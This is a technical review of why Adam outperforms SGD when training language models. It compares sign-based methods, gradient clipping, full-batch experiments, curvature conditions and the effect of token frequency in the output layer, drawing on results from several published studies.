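Sign methods need lower learning rates than Adam because gradient noise does not shorten their steps. Chen and colleagues typically set Lion's learning rate ten times lower than AdamW's and its weight-decay coefficient ten times higher, which leaves the weight shrinkage per step, ηλ, unchanged.

A fixed step can also raise the loss close to a minimum. On a parabola, a step of η towards the minimum lowers the loss only if the parameter is more than η/2 from it.

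Lu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *PowerStep*, show what happens when researchers don't adjust for this. They compared AdamW with Signum and with their own method, PowerStep, giving all of them the same learning-rate schedule, with peaks between 0.0003 and 0.0006. The models trained on batches of about half a million tokens. PowerStep moves each parameter against the momentum's sign by

η |m|^0.1

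An exponent of 0 would give Signum and an exponent of 1 would give SGD. The final validation losses were:

| Model | AdamW | Signum | PowerStep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124M | 2.950 | 2.942 | 2.949 |
| 350M | 2.711 | 2.736 | 2.717 |
| 0.6B | 2.912 | 2.897 | 2.923 |
| 1.7B | 2.780 | 2.794 | 2.799 |
| 4B | 2.690 | 2.680 | 2.712 |
| 8B | 2.660 | 5.045 | 2.688 |

On models of up to 4 billion parameters, Signum did better than AdamW three times and worse twice, with an average difference of about 0.001. At 8 billion, its training failed. Lu and colleagues did not find the cause, but their experiments with Lion suggest that the learning rate is the most likely one. On the same 8-billion-parameter model, Lion was unstable at Signum's rate of 0.0003 and came close to AdamW at 0.00003. PowerStep trained normally at the higher rate, so a slight dependence on the momentum's size was apparently enough to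 prevent the failure.

AdamW was sometimes unstable in these experiments too. Lu and colleagues trained the 350-million-parameter model with AdamW five times, and two runs ended with losses above 6.7. A single failed Signum run is therefore weak evidence about sign methods at 8 billion parameters, especially since Chen and colleagues trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model with Lion without trouble.

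### Why the comparisons disagree

| Comparison | Parameters | Context | Tokens per batch | Sign-momentum against Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues (Lion, against Adafactor) | 1.1B–7.5B | about 1,000 | 3 million | same perplexity |
| Zhao and colleagues | 150M–1.2B | 512 | 131,000 | about equal |
| Orvieto and Gower | 160M | 2,048 | 524,000 | loss 0.06 higher |
| Orvieto and Gower | 160M | 512 | 131,000 | loss about 0.03 higher |
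| Semenov and colleagues | 124M | 512 | 16,000 | worse |
| Semenov and colleagues | 124M | 512 | 262,000 | level or slightly ahead |
| Semenov and colleagues | 720M | 512 | 1 million | worse |
| Pagliardini and colleagues (Lion) | 110M | 1,024 | 66,000 | no better |
| Lu and colleagues | 124M–4B | 1,024 or 2,048 | about 500,000 | loss from 0.015 lower to 0.025 higher |

**Context length.** Orvieto and Gower found that Signum trailed Adam by 1.37 points of perplexity with sequences of 2,048 tokens, but by only about 0.7 with 512. They suggest that Adam does especially well on long sequences. However, they kept 256 sequences in each batch, so the runs with shorter sequences also had a quarter of the tokens per batch and four times as many steps. Any of these three changes could have narrowed the gap. Lu and colleagues used 2,048 tokens for their larger models and saw no consistent deficit,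 so long sequences alone don't make Signum worse than Adam.

**Batch size.** Small batches clearly hurt the sign methods, as expected of an update that takes full steps in noisy directions. But large batches don't guarantee that they match Adam. Signum still did worse than Adam in Orvieto and Gower's experiments, which used batches twice as large as those at which it matched Adam in Semenov and colleagues' experiments.

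Signum's gap to Adam does not grow consistently with model size. Signum fell behind at 720 million parameters in one set of experiments but kept up at 1.2 and 4 billion in others. Model size probably matters mainly because it changes the best learning rate. When Semenov and colleagues went from 124 to 210 million parameters, they had to halve the rate for Signum and Lion, while AdamW's best settings stayed the same. Reusing a smaller model's learning rate is therefore riskier with Signum than with AdamW.

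**Tuning** probably explains more than the other three. The best Adam run in Orvieto and Gower's grid had a learning rate of 0.008, at least 13 times the rates that Lu and colleagues used, and betas of 0.95. An Adam baseline at 0.0006 with betas of (0.9, 0.95) may well be easier to match. Zhao and colleagues tuned the learning rate too, but in steps of about 3.2x, while Orvieto and Gower used steps of 2x and searched the betas jointly.

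The disagreement between Zhao and colleagues and Orvieto and Gower may also be smaller than their conclusions suggest. Orvieto and Gower's 512-token experiment is close to Zhao and colleagues' smallest one, with 160 million parameters instead of 150 million, the same batch size and about 25,000 steps in both. A deficit of 0.7 points on a perplexity in the low twenties is about 0.03 in loss. Zhao and colleagues describe improvements of up to 0.02 from other settings as relatively small. A difference of 0.03 is easy to read as a tie on a plot that also has to show SGD.

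### Do sign-momentum methods reproduce Adam?

Signum and Lion come close to Adam when the batch is large and the learning rate is suitably low. In most language-model comparisons, a stable Signum or Lion run is within a few hundredths of Adam's loss, while SGD is several tenths behind. The evidence that sign-momentum methods beat Adam is much weaker. For language models, it comes from small datasets, short runs, or AdamW baselines whose weight decay or learning rate could probably have been tuned better. The evidence is stronger for image transformers, where Lion's gain was in generalization.

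Choosing one of these optimizers over Adam halves the optimizer memory, but the loss may be 0.03 to 0.06 higher, and the run is more likely to fail if the learning rate is wrong. For explaining why Adam beats SGD, the remaining difference matters less than how close Signum comes. Signum recovers roughly nine tenths of the gap without estimating the gradient's variance, so most of Adam's advantage must come from something the two share. The obvious candidate is that both move parameters by similar distances whether their gradients are large or small.

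## Gradient noise and the full-batch test

Signum comes close to Adam without estimating noise. This casts some doubt on the influential explanation that Adam beats SGD because it copes better with noisy gradients. One can test that explanation by training on the whole dataset at every step, which removes sampling noise. If noise causes the gap between Adam and SGD, the gap should then disappear.

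### What makes noise heavy-tailed

Gradient noise is the minibatch gradient minus the gradient over the whole training set. It averages to zero over many random batches, but it can be large in any one batch. Suppose a parameter's full gradient is 1, and that 99 batches in 100 give a gradient of 2 while the remaining one gives −98. The average is (99 × 2 − 98) / 100 = 1. With a learning rate of 0.01, SGD without momentum moves the parameter 0.02 in the right direction on an ordinary batch and 0.98 in the wrong direction on the extreme one, which undoes 49 ordinary steps. Momentum spreads the setback over several steps but doesn't reduce its total.

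Clipping the gradient at 2 limits the damage to that of one ordinary step, but it also raises the average gradient from 1 to 1.96. With more skewed noise, this kind of bias can reverse the step's direction, as it can in sign descent.

Noise is heavy-tailed when extreme values are common enough to dominate its statistics. In optimization theory, this usually means that the average of ‖noise‖ᵖ is finite for some p between 1 and 2, but the variance, which is the average of ‖noise‖², may be infinite. For example, let the noise exceed a size x with probability x^(−1.5), for every x above 1. One batch in 32 then has noise above 10, and one in 1,000 has noise above 100. Normal noise exceeds five standard deviations only about once in 1.7 million batches. The average size of the heavy-tailed noise is only 3, but its variance is infinite, so an estimate of the variance keeps growing as samples are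 added, typically tenfold for every thousandfold increase in samples.

### The argument from BERT

The case for noise comes from Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Adaptive Methods Good for Attention Models?* (a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who compared optimizers in 2026). Their argument runs:

1. Gradient noise is heavy-tailed in BERT training, where Adam wins, and well concentrated in image training, where SGD wins.
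2. SGD can fail when the noise has infinite variance, while clipped SGD still converges.
3. Adam behaves much like clipping each coordinate.
4. Adam therefore beats SGD on language models because it tolerates heavy-tailed noise.

To measure the noise, they froze each model at its initial weights and computed the distance between each minibatch gradient and the full-dataset gradient. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the distances looked like those from normally distributed noise, and the variance estimate settled. For BERT on Wikipedia and books, a few distances were far larger than the rest, and the variance estimate had not settled after about 10 million samples. BERT's noise became more concentrated during training, while ResNet-50's hardly changed.

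Zhang and colleagues also separated the effects of the model and the data. A BERT model with attention had heavy-tailed noise even on random normal inputs. The same model without attention had heavy-tailed noise on Wikipedia but not on random inputs, so either attention or text was enough to produce heavy tails.

The proof that SGD can fail uses the parabola f(w) = w²/2, whose gradient is w. With noise ξ, one step of SGD gives

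w − η(w + ξ) = (1 − η)w − ηξ

and the average of its square is (1 − η)²w² + η² E[ξ²], where E denotes an average over the noise. If the variance E[ξ²] is infinite, the average squared gradient is infinite after a single step, for any learning rate fixed in advance. A finite training set has only finitely many possible batches, so the variance in a real run can't be infinite. Zhang and colleagues grant that it may be finite in practice, and reply that it can still be too large to be useful.

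Clipping the gradient's norm at a threshold τ makes the variance finite at the price of some bias. For p = 1.5, quadrupling τ doubles their bound on the average squared gradient and halves their bound on the bias. With a well-chosen threshold, the gradient norm after k steps of clipped SGD falls in proportion to

k^(−(p − 1)/(3p − 2))

or faster. The exponent is −1/4 for p = 2, the ordinary case of finite variance, and −1/5 for p = 1.5. Halving the gradient norm thus takes 16 times as many steps in the ordinary case and 32 times as many in the heavy-tailed one. Zhang and colleagues proved that no method using only noisy gradients can improve on these exponents in the worst case.

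The link to Adam goes through RMSprop, which is Adam without momentum. RMSprop's step is always within a factor of 2 of a step that clips the gradient coordinate by coordinate, with the threshold

τ = (ε + √(β2 v)) / √(1 − β2)

and the learning rate 2η / (ε + √(β2 v)), where v is the running average before the new gradient arrives. With β2 = 0.999, the threshold is about 32 times the coordinate's typical gradient, so the clipping affects only real outliers. The matching learning rate differs from one parameter to the next, however, and this has nothing to do with outliers. The equivalence therefore can't tell us whether Adam's advantage comes from the clipping or from the separate learning rates.

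### Clipping in practice

The experiments in the same paper were already hard to explain by noise alone. Clipping the gradient norm improved SGD on BERT, but it remained far behind Adam even after both were extensively tuned. Norm clipping has the best possible rate under heavy-tailed noise, so something else must account for the rest of the gap. Zhang and colleagues pointed to the number of parameters, which appears in their error bound for norm clipping but not for coordinate clipping. On a small transformer, coordinate clipping did about as well as Adam.

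They then built ACClip, which clips each coordinate of the momentum m at a running average of that coordinate's absolute gradient:

τ ← β2 τ + (1 − β2) |g|

w ← w − η min(τ / (|m| + ε), 1) m

The validation losses for BERT were:

| BERT size | Adam | ACClip |
|---|---|---|
| 6 layers | 1.907 | 1.877 |
| 12 layers | 1.718 | 1.615 |
| 24 layers | 1.432 | 1.413 |

On ResNet-50, ACClip reached 73.0% accuracy, between Adam's 71.6% and SGD's 75.4%, as one would expect if clipping helps only against heavy-tailed noise.

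The BERT result is hard to interpret. Under the printed formula, a parameter with a gradient 100 times smaller takes steps 100 times smaller, as it would under SGD. But the learning rate was 0.0001, which is normal for Adam and very low for a method whose steps scale with the gradient. The code probably normalized the step in a way that the formula omits.

Most reviewers leaned towards rejecting the paper, according to NeurIPS's *Meta Review* (2020). The area chair accepted it because of its practical importance, but asked for a fix to two assumptions that can't both hold on an unbounded space.

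### Training on the whole dataset

Kunstner, Chen and colleagues ran the test in *Noise Is Not the Main Factor Behind the Gap* (2023). They already had reason to doubt the noise explanation because runs with different random seeds ended up closer together on language tasks than on image tasks, which is odd if rare extreme batches decide the outcome. They trained five models at five batch sizes each, from a small batch to the whole dataset, minus at most 0.5% that they dropped so the batches divided evenly.

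| Task | Model | Smallest batch | Steps | Full batch | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit images (MNIST) | small convolutional network | 256 | 23,400 | 60,000 | 800 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | ResNet-18 | 64 | 78,100 | 50,000 | 800 |
| News text (PTB) | 2-layer transformer | 16 | 165,900 | 26,520 | 3,200 |
| Wikipedia text (WikiText-2) | 6-layer Transformer-XL | 20 | 32,600 | 16,240 | 320 |
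| Question answering (SQuAD) | pretrained DistilBERT | 32 | 13,705 | 87,680 | 60 |

Batch sizes count images, question-answer pairs or sequences of text. A PTB sequence has 35 tokens and a WikiText-2 sequence about 128, so the full batches for these two tasks hold roughly 0.9 million and 2 million tokens. In a large language-model run, a batch of that size would be a tiny fraction of the training data.

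For every optimizer and batch size, Kunstner and colleagues searched for the best constant learning rate, first in powers of ten and then in half-powers around the best value. They ran three seeds and chose the rate whose worst seed had the lowest final training loss. They tested each method with momentum of 0.9 and without momentum, and kept Adam's default β2 of 0.999.

The gap between Adam and gradient descent was as large in full-batch training as with small batches, or larger. On the language tasks, Adam without momentum beat gradient descent with momentum. Full-batch runs take far fewer steps, so Kunstner and colleagues also compared the methods after similar numbers of steps. On PTB, where they matched the counts closely, at 3,200 to 3,320 steps, the gap grew with batch size. It also grew on WikiText-2 and SQuAD, though runs with smaller batches still took more steps there.

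Beyond a certain batch size, increasing the batch left SGD's loss at each step nearly unchanged, while Adam reached a given loss in fewer steps as the batch grew. This pattern was not clear on the image tasks. On CIFAR-10, SGD gained as much from larger batches as Adam did, which Kunstner and colleagues tentatively attribute to batch normalization.

To find out what Adam does right without noise, they added normalized gradient descent and sign descent. On the language tasks, the four methods compared as follows:

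| Method | Small batches | Whole dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | well behind Adam | still well behind |
| Normalized gradient descent | better than sign descent | better than gradient descent, worse than sign descent |
| Sign descent | worst, sometimes behind SGD | close to Adam |
| Adam | best | best, or level with sign descent |

Momentum helped all the methods more as batches grew. With it, full-batch sign descent closed most of the gap between gradient descent and Adam, and beat Adam on some tasks. This version averages the signs rather than the gradients, which should do little harm without sampling noise. Some randomness remained because the PTB and WikiText-2 models used dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. Without dropout, training losses were lower, but sign descent still closed most of the gap. Kunstner later summarized these findings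 in his lecture slides as "Noise is not the problem" and "Normalization is not enough".

The experiment's main weakness is that its training runs were short. Running Transformer-XL in full batch for 320 steps took 8 to 10 hours, and a hundred times as many steps would have taken over a month. The full-batch results may therefore describe only the beginning of training. The learning rates were also constant, and a warmup might have helped SGD if the loss is especially hard to optimize near the starting point. All the models were small by 2023 standards.

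### What survives of the noise argument

Most steps in the 2019 argument still hold. Kunstner and colleagues repeated the noise measurements at initialization and again found heavier tails on text than on images. Full-batch results don't affect the proof that SGD can fail when the noise has infinite variance, or the algebra that relates RMSprop to clipping. But the conclusion that heavy-tailed noise causes the gap between Adam and SGD fails, because the gap persists in full-batch training, where there is no such noise.

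Noise could still add to the gap between Adam and SGD in small-batch training, and Kunstner and colleagues don't rule out that heavy-tailed noise describes small-batch dynamics better than normal noise does. Their results show that handling noise is useful, since Adam beat sign descent by a wide margin with small batches and by little or nothing with full ones. This fits the earlier evidence that Adam's running averages matter. But if noise were the main cause of the gap between Adam and SGD, that gap should narrow as batches grow, and on the language tasks it widened.

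### Theory since the full-batch test

Much of the newer theory on heavy-tailed noise weakens the claim that SGD fails under it. Fatkhullin, Hübler and Lan (2025), in *Can SGD Handle Heavy-Tailed Noise?*, call the parabola example "fairly artificial". The average squared gradient is infinite there, but the average of |w|ᵖ remains finite, and SGD converges by that measure. For convex losses, which have no separate valleys, they prove that plain SGD reaches the best possible rate. For the non-convex losses of neural networks, it is slower than clipping or normalization. At p = 1.5, halving the gradient norm takes 64 times as many samples with SGD and 32 times as many with the other two. SGD is also less reliable. At p = 1.5, cutting the chance of a bad run tenfold can multiply the samples it needs by 100, while the number that normalized methods need grows only logarithmically as that chance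 shrinks.

*Vanilla SGD with Momentum Survives Heavy-Tailed Noise* (Yamada, Sato and Iiduka, 2026) extends the convergence result to SGD with momentum, again at a slower rate than the normalized version. When p is below 2, the proof needs a different smoothness condition from the standard one. The experiments use only synthetic functions.

Normalization can handle heavy-tailed noise without clipping. Hübler, Fatkhullin and He (2024), in *From Gradient Clipping to Normalization for Heavy Tailed SGD*, prove that normalized SGD attains the optimal rate if one knows the problem's constants. *Revisiting Gradient Normalization and Clipping for Nonconvex SGD under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, from the same year, reaches a similar conclusion, but Hübler and colleagues point out that its assumptions imply light tails. They also trained a recurrent language model and found that tuned clipping became more frequent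 during training until it acted on every step, which makes clipped SGD the same as normalized SGD. The theory of clipping instead requires a rising threshold, so that clipping becomes rarer.

Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* that Signum and Lion converge at the same rate as clipped SGD, with exponent −(p − 1)/(3p − 2). They note that nobody has proved a comparable result for Adam, and that earlier work shows Adam can converge poorly under heavy-tailed noise without clipping. Fang, Demmel and Lavaei (2026) give a guarantee for Adam-like methods in *Why is Normalization Preferred?*, but only if the optimizer normalizes the whole step after dividing by √v. Clipping the step instead can fail in the worst case, because the same noisy gradients determine both the step and the rescaling.

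None of these theorems shows that Adam beats SGD on a transformer. They bound the worst case over broad classes of functions, and a transformer's loss may not resemble that case. Most of the advantage they give to normalized methods depends on noise. With the noise set to zero, the bound of Hübler and colleagues reduces to a rate that ordinary gradient descent also achieves, so it gives no reason to expect a gap in full-batch training. The theorems do explain why normalizing or clipping makes SGD more reliable when some batches produce extreme gradients, which helps in long, expensive runs whatever causes the Adam-SGD gap.

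### Why cleaner gradients help the sign more

Suppose a parameter's full gradient is g and its minibatch gradient has normally distributed noise with standard deviation 100|g|. SGD's average step is η|g| in the right direction at any batch size, though larger batches make the steps less erratic. Sign descent always takes a step of length η, so its average progress depends on how often the sign is right. The table shows the average progress per step as the batch grows. The Adam column uses the noise factor 1/√(1 + σ²/m²) and assumes that Adam averages over enough steps for m to settle near g.

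| Batch size | Noise relative to g | SGD | Sign descent | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 100 | η\|g\| | 0.008 η | 0.01 η |
| 100× | 10 | η\|g\| | 0.08 η | 0.10 η |
| 10,000× | 1 | η\|g\| | 0.68 η | 0.71 η |
| 1,000,000× | 0.1 | η\|g\| | 1.00 η | 1.00 η |

Sign descent's steps point in almost random directions with the smallest batch, but nearly all point the right way with the largest. At a fixed learning rate, its average progress grows about 125-fold from the smallest batch to the largest, while SGD's does not change.

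Normalized gradient descent probably falls in between for a similar reason. Noise makes the minibatch gradient longer, so dividing by its length shortens the useful part of the step. Increasing the batch size removes this effect but stops helping once the gradient's length is mostly signal. Normalization also leaves the ratios between coordinates the same as in the raw gradient.

Less gradient noise speeds up SGD only if it allows a higher learning rate, and curvature also limits that rate. On a parabola with curvature h, gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηh at each step, so it diverges when η is above 2/h, even with an exact gradient. If curvature already sets the limit in small-batch training, a larger batch doesn't change SGD's best learning rate, and the loss follows the same path, as it did in the language experiments.

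## Clipped SGD and the size of the step

The curvature that limits SGD's learning rate changes during training, so a fixed rate has to be low enough for the sharpest point on the path and is too low everywhere else. Clipping partly removes this restriction. On a language model with 7 billion parameters, SGD with two kinds of clipping reached a final loss within 0.05 of Adam's, using a learning rate about a thousand times higher than plain SGD's best.

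### Curvature that grows with the gradient

Most convergence proofs assume a single number L that limits the curvature of the loss everywhere. Zhang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Why gradient clipping accelerates training*, replaced this with a weaker condition:

‖H‖ ≤ L0 + L1 ‖g‖

g is the full gradient at some point, H is the Hessian there, and ‖H‖ is the largest curvature in any direction. L0 is the bound on curvature where the gradient is zero, and L1 sets how quickly the bound grows with the length of the gradient. Setting L1 to zero gives the usual assumption that curvature is bounded by a constant.

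The function f(x) = x⁴ shows the difference. Its gradient is 4x³ and its curvature is 12x², which no constant L can limit for all x. The weaker condition holds everywhere with L0 = 0.16 and L1 = 10. Now start at x = 30, where the gradient is 108,000. One step of gradient descent gives

x − 4ηx³ = (1 − 4ηx²) x

which lands further from the minimum than before unless η is below 1/(2x²), or 1/1,800. With η = 0.0005, just inside the limit, the path goes from 30 to −24 to 3.6 and then crawls. At x = 0.1 each step removes only 0.002% of the remaining distance, and getting that far takes about 25,000 steps. Clipping the gradient at 0.1 allows a learning rate of 1, which is 2,000 times higher. x then falls by 0.1 per step until it is close to the minimum, and it passes 0.1 after about 310 steps. (A few fixed rates do better by luck. From x = 30, a rate of 1/3,600 lands exactly on zero.)

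The general result has the same form. Let M be the longest gradient at any point whose loss is no higher than the starting loss, and let Δ be the distance from the starting loss to the lowest possible one. To find a point where the gradient is no longer than s, gradient descent with a suitable fixed rate needs at most

4 (L1 M + L0) Δ / s²

steps, and clipped gradient descent needs at most

20 L0 Δ / s² + 20 max(1, L1²) Δ / L0

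The second term does not grow as s shrinks, so when s is small, only L0 matters for the clipped method, while the largest gradient, M, also matters for the fixed rate.

Zhang, He and colleagues also used two functions to argue that a fixed learning rate cannot avoid this slowdown. One grows exponentially away from its minimum, so the learning rate can be at most roughly 2(log M + 1) / (L1 M). The other has a long, gentle slope, which takes very many steps to descend at that rate. Crawshaw, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Unbounded Smoothness of Generalized SignSGD*, found errors in this lower bound and proved a corrected version, which still contains the factor L1 M, up to a logarithm. The bound applies only to a constant learning rate. Language-model runs use warmup and decay, which should help when the sharp regions come at a predictable time.

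The evidence that real networks meet the condition is mixed. Zhang, He and colleagues estimated curvature from how much the gradient changed along the next step. Curvature rose with the gradient's length on a recurrent language model, but not on an image network trained with its usual recipe. In both cases the correlation appeared mainly in runs with clipping and large learning rates. They suggest that without clipping, the optimizer has to stay in a region where curvature hardly varies. The correlation therefore depends partly on the training method.

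Theorists still use the (L0, L1)-smoothness condition. *Convergence of Clipped SGD on Convex (L0, L1)-Smooth Functions* (2025) proves that, with proper clipping, L1 adds only a separate term to SGD's convergence bound on convex losses. *Adaptive Normalized Gradient Method for (L0, L1)-smooth Problems* (2026) presents a method that estimates both constants during the run.

### The same condition for each coordinate

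Norm clipping multiplies the whole gradient by one number, so it can't help if some parameters need much shorter steps than others. Crawshaw and colleagues found that transformers are like this. On a 2-layer and a 6-layer model, the condition seemed to hold for the gradient as a whole, but L0 and L1 differed greatly between layers and even between single coordinates. They therefore gave each coordinate its own pair of constants and analysed an optimizer that they call generalized signSGD:

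v ← β2 v + (1 − β2) m²

w ← w − η m / √v

"Robustness to Unbounded Smoothness of Generalized SignSGD" studies an update that divides the momentum m by √v, where v is a running average of m² with decay rate β2. Setting β2 = 0 gives Signum, and replacing m² with g², the squared gradient, gives Adam without bias correction or ε. The paper proves that the method converges about as fast as clipped SGD without needing clipping, because dividing by √v already limits each step. When β2 = 0, the bound no longer depends on the largest gradient M.

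If Adam's denominator already has the same effect as clipping, then clipping the gradient's norm should add little to Adam. Crawshaw and colleagues trained a 16-layer GPT-2 model with Adam and a threshold so low that it clipped every batch. The final perplexity was 27.92 with clipping and 27.97 without. Norm clipping helps SGD more. On a recurrent language model, it lowered SGD's test perplexity from 65.5 to 59.3, close to Adam's 58.9. On transformers, clipped SGD remains much further behind Adam, as in the 160-million-parameter runs of Orvieto and Gower, so a sharp loss at a few moments in training can't be SGD's only problem.

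### How far each optimizer moves the weights

Glentis and colleagues began by observing that SGD hardly moves a language model's weights. They trained a 130-million-parameter transformer on web text for 5,000 steps of about 524,000 tokens. The best peak learning rate was 0.003 for Adam and 0.5 for SGD, which diverged at higher rates. For most of the run, Adam's effective learning rate averaged between about 100 and 10,000 in each layer, two to four orders of magnitude higher than SGD's, which never exceeded 0.5.

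Adam's updates were also more than 100 times longer. Glentis and colleagues say that SGD's weights stay about 50 times closer to their starting point than Adam's, but the final distances they report for this model, 1,300 for Adam and 34 for SGD, differ by a factor of 38.

These averages overstate how large a single learning rate would have to be, because parameters with tiny gradients have huge effective rates and dominate the mean. In the earlier example with gradients of 100 and 0.01, the mean of Adam's two effective rates is 5,000 times the first parameter's rate.

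The argument for large learning rates is that the gradients are short relative to the weights. Glentis and colleagues divided the length of each layer's weights by the length of its gradient and found ratios from 1,000 to 100,000 during training, compared with about 1 to 1,000 in earlier work on convolutional networks. At a ratio of 10,000, a learning rate of 0.5 changes the weights by 0.005% of their length per step. Even if all 5,000 steps pointed the same way, they would add up to only 25% of the weights' length.

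Larger batches make the problem worse because they average out noise, which shortens the gradient. The mean ratio rose from 5,900 with 64 sequences per batch to 23,000 with 2,048 and 58,000 with 65,536. If the gradient were pure noise, the ratio would have risen 32-fold over that range instead of tenfold, so much of the gradient's length at the largest batch is probably signal.

They also prove an upper bound on the gradient's expected length by treating frequent and rare tokens separately. Frequent tokens contribute the model's remaining prediction errors, plus sampling noise that shrinks as the batch grows. Rare tokens contribute little because they seldom occur and the model gives them low probabilities. This explains why the gradients are short, but whether a long step is safe depends on the curvature.

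### Two kinds of clipping

Glentis and colleagues found two irregularities that make SGD diverge at high learning rates. First, the gradient of a whole layer sometimes spikes, mostly early in training. Second, in the output layer, which has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary, the rows of frequent tokens get much longer gradients than the others. They prove that early in training the squared length of a row's gradient grows at least roughly in proportion to the token's frequency, so the row of a token 10,000 times as common as another gets a gradient at least about 100 times as long.

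They wrote a clipping rule for each. For the spikes, they limit the typical change per weight in a layer:

w ← w − clip(η m), where clip(u) = u · min(1, τ / RMS(u))

RMS(u) is the root mean square of the entries of u. For the output layer, they first limit the momentum mᵢ of each token's row:

m̃ᵢ = mᵢ · min(1, δ / ‖mᵢ‖)

and then apply the layer rule to η m̃. The row threshold δ was 0.001 throughout. The layer threshold τ was 0.0005 for the two smaller models, 0.0002 for the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.0001 for the largest. That is between a tenth and a quarter of Adam's peak learning rate on the same model, which is about as far as Adam moves a weight whose gradient is mostly noise.

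The final validation losses were:

| Model | Training tokens | Adam | Plain SGD (peak rate) | Clipped SGD (peak rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130M | 2.6 billion | 3.11 | 5.07 (0.5) | 3.24 (100) |
| 350M | 7.8 billion | 2.78 | 4.14 (0.5) | 2.85 (200) |
| 1B | 20 billion | 2.51 | 3.95 (0.5) | 2.60 (300) |
| 7B | 100 billion | 2.21 | 3.48 (0.25) | 2.26 (300) |

Clipped SGD closed 93% to 96% of the gap between plain SGD and Adam at every model size. On eight multiple-choice and question-answering tests, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 57.6% with Adam, 55.2% with clipped SGD and 31.9% with plain SGD. When the 130-million-parameter model trained on 20 times as many tokens, the losses were 2.85 for Adam, 2.89 for clipped SGD and 3.40 for plain SGD. Clipped SGD did less well on a GPT-2 model with 125 million parameters, where its final loss was 0.26 higher than Adam's.

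Clipped SGD got this close to Adam's loss while moving the weights less. On the 130-million-parameter model, its weights ended at a distance of 390 from their starting point, less than a third of the distance with Adam, so most of the distance Adam moves the weights can't be necessary for a low loss.

Neither rule works alone. On the 130-million-parameter model:

| Clipping | Peak learning rate | Validation loss |
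|---|---|---|
| Layers only | 0.5 | 5.06 |
| Layers only | 1 | 7.29 (diverged) |
| Layers only | 5 | 7.12 (diverged) |
| Token rows only | 0.5 | 5.00 |
| Token rows only | 1 | 4.52 |
| Token rows only | 5 | 6.35 (diverged) |
| Both | 100 | 3.24 |

At a learning rate of 0.5, either clipping rule gives almost the same loss as plain SGD. Clipping helps only when it permits a higher rate, as the step-size explanation predicts. Clipping the token rows raises the usable rate a little, while clipping the layers alone does not.

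### Is the problem step size or imbalance?

Glentis and colleagues conclude that the lack of large learning rates is a key limit on SGD. But the rule for token rows does more than prevent accidents. It gives each row its own effective learning rate:

η · min(1, δ / ‖mᵢ‖)

With η = 100 and δ = 0.001, a row whose momentum has length 0.1 gets an effective rate of 1, and a row whose momentum has length 0.0005 gets the full 100. Their updates have lengths 0.1 and 0.05, so clipping reduces a 200:1 ratio to 2:1. Adam would make the two updates about equal. Clipped SGD therefore restores part of Adam's normalization in the layer where gradients are most unequal, and its success is also evidence that imbalance holds SGD back.

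Glentis and colleagues argue that the clipping is mild. For 98% of the run, it clipped fewer than 100 of the 32,000 token rows, and most of the time it clipped no whole layer. After an unstable early phase, the updates before and after clipping pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity close to 1.

These counts show that the method is not effectively sign descent, because nearly all the weights receive ordinary SGD updates. They are weaker evidence that imbalance doesn't matter, because the 100 clipped rows are probably those of the most frequent tokens, which can account for nearly half of all text. Without clipping, those rows would limit the safe learning rate for all the other weights. The similarity measure also compares single steps from weights that clipping has already kept stable, whereas divergence builds up over many steps. Even at a cosine similarity of 0.99,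 the part of one update perpendicular to the other is 14% of its length.

Making SGD's steps longer without changing their direction doesn't help. Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025), in *Is your batch size the problem?*, trained a 160-million-parameter model on batches of about 524,000 tokens and combined the direction of one optimizer's step with the length of the other's. Adam's direction with SGD's length did about as well as Adam, while SGD's direction with Adam's length did about as badly as SGD, even after they retuned the learning rate. Norm clipping, which also keeps the direction, was needed to prevent divergence at this batch size but closed little of the gap between SGD and Adam. Capping the largest 10% of momentum coordinates, which changes the direction, closed part of the gap.

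An experiment by Zhao and colleagues helps to reconcile the two views. They built a variant of Adam with one denominator per layer instead of one per parameter. It trained poorly until they gave each token's row in the output layer its own denominator. The effective learning rates of those rows then differed by several orders of magnitude, while those of the other weight matrices were very similar. Zhao and colleagues next used the variant only for the output and normalization layers and trained everything else with SGD, at learning rates of up to 3,160. The model did about as well as with the full variant, though slightly worse than with Adam. Using SGD for the output and normalization layers and the variant for the rest did not recover the performance.

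Most of a transformer's weights seem to need large, fairly uniform steps. SGD can take such steps, but it fails to, largely because a small set of parameters has unusually large gradients. In the 2026 comparison by Zhang, Islamov and colleagues, using Adam for the output layer alone closed 69% of the gap on a 50-million-parameter model, which also suggests that this layer is the main obstacle.

The improvement is large partly because the baseline was weak. Glentis and colleagues fixed SGD's momentum at 0.9 and did not use clipping with plain SGD. Zhao and colleagues ran SGD at 0.98 because it needed more momentum than the other methods. Srećković and colleagues got their best SGD results at 0.95 or 0.98. At the same number of tokens per batch as the 130-million-parameter runs, their tuned and norm-clipped SGD finished with a loss about 0.8 higher than Adam's, compared with 1.96 higher for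 Glentis and colleagues' plain SGD. The datasets and token budgets differ, but ordinary tuning and norm clipping would probably have provided a good part of the reported gain. Clipped SGD also used a momentum of 0.9, so tuning the momentum might shrink the remaining gap of 0.05 to 0.13 between it and Adam.

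## Rare words and token frequency

SGD can't use a high learning rate partly because frequent tokens get much larger gradients in the output layer than other tokens do. Rare tokens get such small gradients that their weights barely move at any learning rate that is stable for frequent tokens. This matters because rare tokens together make up a large part of text.

### Zipf's law

In most large collections of text, the kth most frequent word is about 1/k as common as the most frequent one. This regularity, called Zipf's law, also holds roughly for the tokens into which language models split text. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it gives the kth token a frequency of

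π = 1 / (11.4 k)

where 11.4 is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/50,000, so the frequencies add up to 1. The most common token then makes up 8.8% of the text, and the token at rank 10,000 occurs once in about 114,000 positions.

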